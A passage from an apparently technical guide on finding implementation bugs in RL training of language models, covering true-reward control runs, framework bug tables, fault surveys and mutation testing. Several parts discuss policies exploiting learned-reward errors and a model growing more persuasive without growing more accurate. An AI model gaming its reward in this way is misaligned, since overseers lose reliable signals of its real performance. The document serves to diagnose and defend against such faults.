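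- The reward model never saw the story at all. It scored the argument from the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.

Fluri and colleagues then trained with the full stories. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. In another run, they kept the new set-up but reintroduced the two problems.

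| Run | Stories | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Did accuracy fall as the learned reward rose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, Llama 2 | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | About 52% | About 50% | Yes, slightly |
| Corrected set-up, Llama 3.1 | Complete for both | 49% | 72% | No |
| Corrected set-up with the problems restored | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | – | Little better than guessing | No |

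The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that the missing text prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. It doesn't explain why accuracy fell in the original run, because restoring the problems didn't make accuracy fall again. Something else in the new set-up, such as the newer model or the added reasoning, must have prevented the fall, but Fluri and colleagues didn't test these separately. Their summary attributes the fall entirely to the missing text, which their experiment doesn't show.

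A true-reward run would have exposed the first problem. The dataset stores the correct answers, so a program can give a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. If only 12–14% of the shortened stories contain enough information to answer the question and the policy has to guess on the rest, its best possible accuracy is about 56–57%. Accuracy would have stopped rising there, well below any sensible pass mark, and no change to the reward model could have helped. But a developer who checked only whether the score improved might have accepted a rise from 52% to 57%.

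The same run would have missed the second problem, because a program that holds the correct answer doesn't need the story. If the policy had been given full stories, the control could have passed while the reward model was still scoring arguments it couldn't check. A developer could find that fault by measuring how often the reward model prefers a correct argument to an equally polished wrong one. Best-of-n sampling with the reward model would also show the fault, because accuracy would hardly improve.

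Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate. They withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long text either, and earlier research had also used judges who couldn't read the whole story. They added that popular training frameworks commonly cut long inputs. Fluri and colleagues object that the paper mentions none of this, and that judges in the earlier research had other help. Whether or not the setup was realistic, the true-reward run matters for interpreting the result. If the model had almost no way to become more accurate, the finding that it became more persuasive without becoming more accurate means less.

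The paper's programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. The reward came from a program that ran the two easiest tests for each problem. Fluri and colleagues didn't repeat that training, so the effect of the limits is unknown.

### Silent bugs in language-model frameworks

In Verma's experience, most reports of broken GRPO involve the connections between the training code, the inference engine and the library that spreads work over GPUs. *What Broke & Why* lists many such bugs with their issue numbers, so developers can check whether a particular version has them. The table also includes Lambert's two bugs from the first section.

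| Bug | Effect | Likely result of a true-reward run |
|---|---|---|
| The inference engine doesn't receive new weights after its memory-saving sleep mode (TRL; Verma) | The reward never moves | Fails, if it also uses sleep mode |
| Padding counts as text in responses that never finish (VeRL; Verma) | Errors in the loss, the KL penalty and the advantages | Passes if nearly all responses finish |
| Training and evaluation format the prompt differently (Verma) | The training reward rises and the test score falls | Fails if judged by the test score |
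| The reward function returns nothing, and the trainer reads this as 0 (Verma) | Failed scoring looks like a real score | Often passes |
| The reward goes to the last slot of a padded sequence (Lambert) | Shorter responses lose their reward | Depends on the response lengths |
| Old probabilities stand in for current ones (Lambert) | Clipping never activates | Often passes on an easy task |

Whether the control catches the padding bug can depend on the task it uses. Verma considers the bug especially dangerous in software repair, where many episodes never produce the end-of-text marker. The same code could pass a true-reward run on short maths problems.

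A test can also miss misplaced rewards if all its responses have the same length. Suppose PPO pads four responses of 50, 80, 80 and 120 tokens to a length of 120 and puts each reward in slot 120. Only the longest response gets its reward, because slot 120 is padding in the other three and the code ignores it. If all four had the same length, slot 120 would be the right place and the bug would have no effect. A text probe for this bug therefore needs correct answers of different lengths. It also needs PPO, since GRPO gives the whole response one advantage and never assigns the reward to a token.

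Treating a missing reward as 0 can be harmless or harmful, depending on the range of the real rewards. If a verifier gives 1 or 0, scoring a check that returns no result as 0 only makes the response look wrong. But if a reward model gives three responses −1, −2 and −3 and crashes on a fourth, a score of 0 makes the fourth the best of the group. Its GRPO advantage is about 1.34, so the policy learns to write responses that cause crashes. A test run with true rewards of 0 and 1 would not reveal this bug. Verma's remedy is to stop the run whenever the reward function returns something other than a number.

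The most direct check on old probabilities is the share of tokens that clipping affects. Lambert treats 0% as a sign that clipping isn't active and more than 50% as a sign that the policy is changing too fast. But 0% is correct when the code makes only one update per batch.

Some errors change the algorithm without stopping the model from learning. Qi and colleagues fixed a bug in VeRL's version of Dr. GRPO, a variant designed to remove two biases from GRPO, one of which comes from dividing each response's loss by its length. With this division, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth as much penalty per token as a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so the model has less reason to avoid long wrong answers. A model trained with code that kept this division by mistake would still learn, and might well pass a true-reward test. Comparing against a second implementation, as Qi and colleagues did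 with Oat, makes such an error more likely to be noticed. The defaults have to match for this comparison to work, because Verma reports that TRL, VeRL and Open-R1 average the loss in different ways and get different scores from the same recipe.

### Surveys of reported faults

These cases come from the few developers who wrote them up. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) examines a broader sample of 761 forum posts and issue reports about four popular frameworks. Only 27 described a clear fault specific to deep reinforcement learning. The paper sorts these into 11 types, such as a missing terminal state, a wrong update rule and missing exploration. In one example, an agent learning to balance a pole always took the action its network rated highest, never tried anything else, and got stuck at a mediocre score.

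They then asked 19 practitioners which types of fault they had met. At least 37% had seen each type, and 89% had seen missing exploration, which 63% rated as both serious and hard to fix. Exploration faults affect training with either reward, so a run with the true reward would usually fail too. However, the failure would look the same as when the code is correct but rewards are too rare.

Nikanjam and colleagues also built a tool, DRLinter, that looks for these faults by analysing the code without running it. On 21 faulty programs, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms, though 15 of the programs contained faults that the researchers had inserted. DRLinter takes almost no compute to run, but it covers only DQN.

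A later survey, *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), started from 2,787 posts and issue reports and focused on people who use an existing library instead of writing the algorithm. Many of its 48 fault types are poor choices of settings, and others are problems in the reward function, such as missing or unnecessary normalisation. One type, letting episodes vary in length where a fixed length would work better, arises only in reward learning.

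We can't estimate from either survey how common the bugs in the earlier cases are, because Nikanjam and colleagues excluded ordinary programming mistakes, and Thomas and colleagues dropped the earlier survey's categories for general coding errors. Both exclusions would probably cover a reversed sign or a story cut short, and mistakes like these caused much of the damage in the cases above.

### Planting faults on purpose

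Mutation testing measures how often a test detects known faults that researchers put into working code. In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues applied it to PPO, A2C and DQN on two standard tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). They trained 20 agents with each fault and 20 without it, then tested whether the two groups' returns differed. All the agents trained on the environment's own reward, except when the fault deliberately corrupted that reward, so the experiment measures how often comparing true-reward returns across many agents detects a fault.

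| Planted fault | Combinations of algorithm and task where the returns revealed it |
|---|---|
| Wrong loss function | 6 of 6 |
| Agent's state never updated | 6 of 6 |
| Next state and reward unrelated to the action | 6 of 6 |
| No discounting | 5 of 6 |
| Unsuitable activation function (sigmoid) | 4 of 6 |
| Previous observation and reward repeated | 2 of 6 |
| Random noise added to the reward | 1 of 6 |
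| Terminal state missing | 1 of 6 |

The comparison succeeded in 49 of 68 cases (72%) across all the faults. Some of the misses were inconclusive, so they don't show that the fault was harmless.

That rate took 40 training runs per comparison. Tambon and colleagues also paired faulty agents with healthy ones and counted how often the faulty agent earned less than 90% of the healthy agent's score, which is closer to the pass mark a developer might use. With PPO on CartPole, only 5% of agents with a missing terminal state fell below that level, so a developer with this bug would have about a 23% chance of seeing at least one failure in five runs. Agents trained on noisy rewards never fell below the 90% level.

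The delayed-reward probe is much better suited to the first of these faults, because one short run is enough to reveal code that ignores the end of an episode. Tambon and colleagues also used a more sensitive statistical test, which compared whole distributions of returns and detected the missing terminal state in three combinations where the simpler test had failed.

Thomas and colleagues planted milder faults, mainly bad settings, and trained ten agents with and without each one. They counted a fault as detectable if the agents did significantly worse on the starting positions from training. Four kinds of fault applied to PPO: changes to the discount factor, the entropy bonus, or the number of steps between updates, and stopping training too early. On average, 85% of the faulty versions were detectable on LunarLander but only 10% on CartPole. PPO usually masters CartPole easily, so it can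 succeed even with poor settings. A true-reward run on a very easy task is therefore a weak test of settings.

Tambon and colleagues concluded the opposite, that faults are harder to detect in more complex tasks. Both conclusions can be right because they concern different faults. A coding error often ruins performance on any task, and the greater noise on LunarLander makes some of the damage harder to see. In Tambon and colleagues' results, the detection rate for PPO was 8 of 12 on both tasks, while the rate for A2C fell from 10 of 12 on CartPole to 7 of 12 on LunarLander.

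The starting positions used in the final evaluation also affect whether it detects a fault. For PPO on LunarLander, Thomas and colleagues detected 8% of faulty agents from easy starting positions and 73% from hard ones. A developer shouldn't expect quite as large an improvement, because the researchers chose the hard positions using a predictor trained on each known fault. Still, testing the agent from unusual positions requires no further training.

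Omitting a detail that appears in no paper's equations can do as much harm as a coding mistake. In *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to implementation details such as reward scaling, rather than to clipping, which usually gets the credit. An implementation that lacks these details can follow the published algorithm exactly and still score too low with either reward. A true-reward run detects the problem only if the passing score comes from an implementation that includes them.

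### Which check catches which fault

In the table, "caught" means the check gives a result that correct code normally wouldn't. "Depends" means the result varies with the task, the settings or the reward's path through the code. The true-reward column assumes the true reward goes through as much of the learned reward's code as possible. The opposite swap runs the learned reward with a trusted optimiser.

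| Fault | True reward | Uninformative reward | Probe task | Opposite swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong loss, or reversed sign in shared code | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Sampler never receives the new weights | Caught | Missed | Depends | Missed |
| End of episode ignored | Depends | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Misplaced reward, padding in the loss, old probabilities | Depends | Missed | Depends | Missed |
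| Training-inference mismatch | Depends | Depends | Depends | Missed |
| Score that rises whatever the reward | Missed | Caught | Depends | Missed |
| Policy sees too little of the input | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Reward model sees too little of the input | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Learned reward on the wrong scale | Depends | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Missing reward read as zero | Depends | Missed | Depends | Depends |
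| Fault in retraining the reward model | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends |
| Reward errors that the policy can exploit | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends |

A miss can still help to locate the fault, since a pass points to the parts that the check left out.

#### Code that the substitution bypasses

The control replaces the reward model with the true reward, so it can't test how the reward model reads its input. The clearest example is Wen and colleagues' reward model, which never received the story. A simple additional test is to save a few dozen texts with the scores the reward model gave them at the end of fitting, then score the same texts inside the training pipeline. If the two sets of scores aren't almost the same, the pipeline has changed the text, the formatting or the model. This test wouldn't find a fault that was already present during fitting, such as the missing story.

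#### Errors that cancel

Two faults can hide each other, as the reversed signs did in the KL penalty. A single fault can also cancel out under one algorithm and not another. Lambert lists the mistake of including the prompt's tokens in the policy's loss. In GRPO, all responses in a group share the same prompt $x$, so on the first update the mistake adds

$$\sum_i A_i\,\nabla \log \pi(x) = \nabla \log \pi(x) \sum_i A_i = 0$$

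because the advantages $A_i$ in a group add up to zero. The mistake has no effect there if the code gives every token equal weight. If the code divides each response's loss by its length, the terms no longer cancel, and PPO's advantages needn't add up to zero either. A developer could pass a true-reward run with one algorithm, switch to another, and activate a bug that had been in the code all along.

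Tambon and colleagues looked for such interactions by planting several faults at once. They were interested in combinations that are harder to find than the separate faults because fewer tests detect them.

#### Faults that appear only while the reward is being retrained

The true reward never changes during a run, so a control that uses it can't reveal jumps in scale after retraining or old rewards left in memory. Rahtz's dropout correction is in the same category, because it changed a predictor that was learning alongside the policy. The opposite swap on the final, frozen reward may find lasting damage, but not a problem that disrupted training and then disappeared. Detecting a temporary problem requires the retraining step on synthetic labels described in the design section, with a log of the rewards' mean and spread before and after each update.

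#### Exploitation of reward errors

A correct true reward has no errors to exploit, so the control can pass with a KL penalty that is much too weak for a learned reward, and a developer who sets the penalty during that run might not notice. Verma describes a common pattern in which the training reward rises steadily, the divergence from the starting model grows without limit, and the score on separate test problems falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. With the true reward, the same weak penalty might do no harm, because moving further from the starting model would still bring better answers. Best-of-n may never sample the responses that the reward model overrates, so the developer also needs an independent score, like the stricter check for faulty verifiers. The developer should stop the learned-reward run when that score starts to fall.
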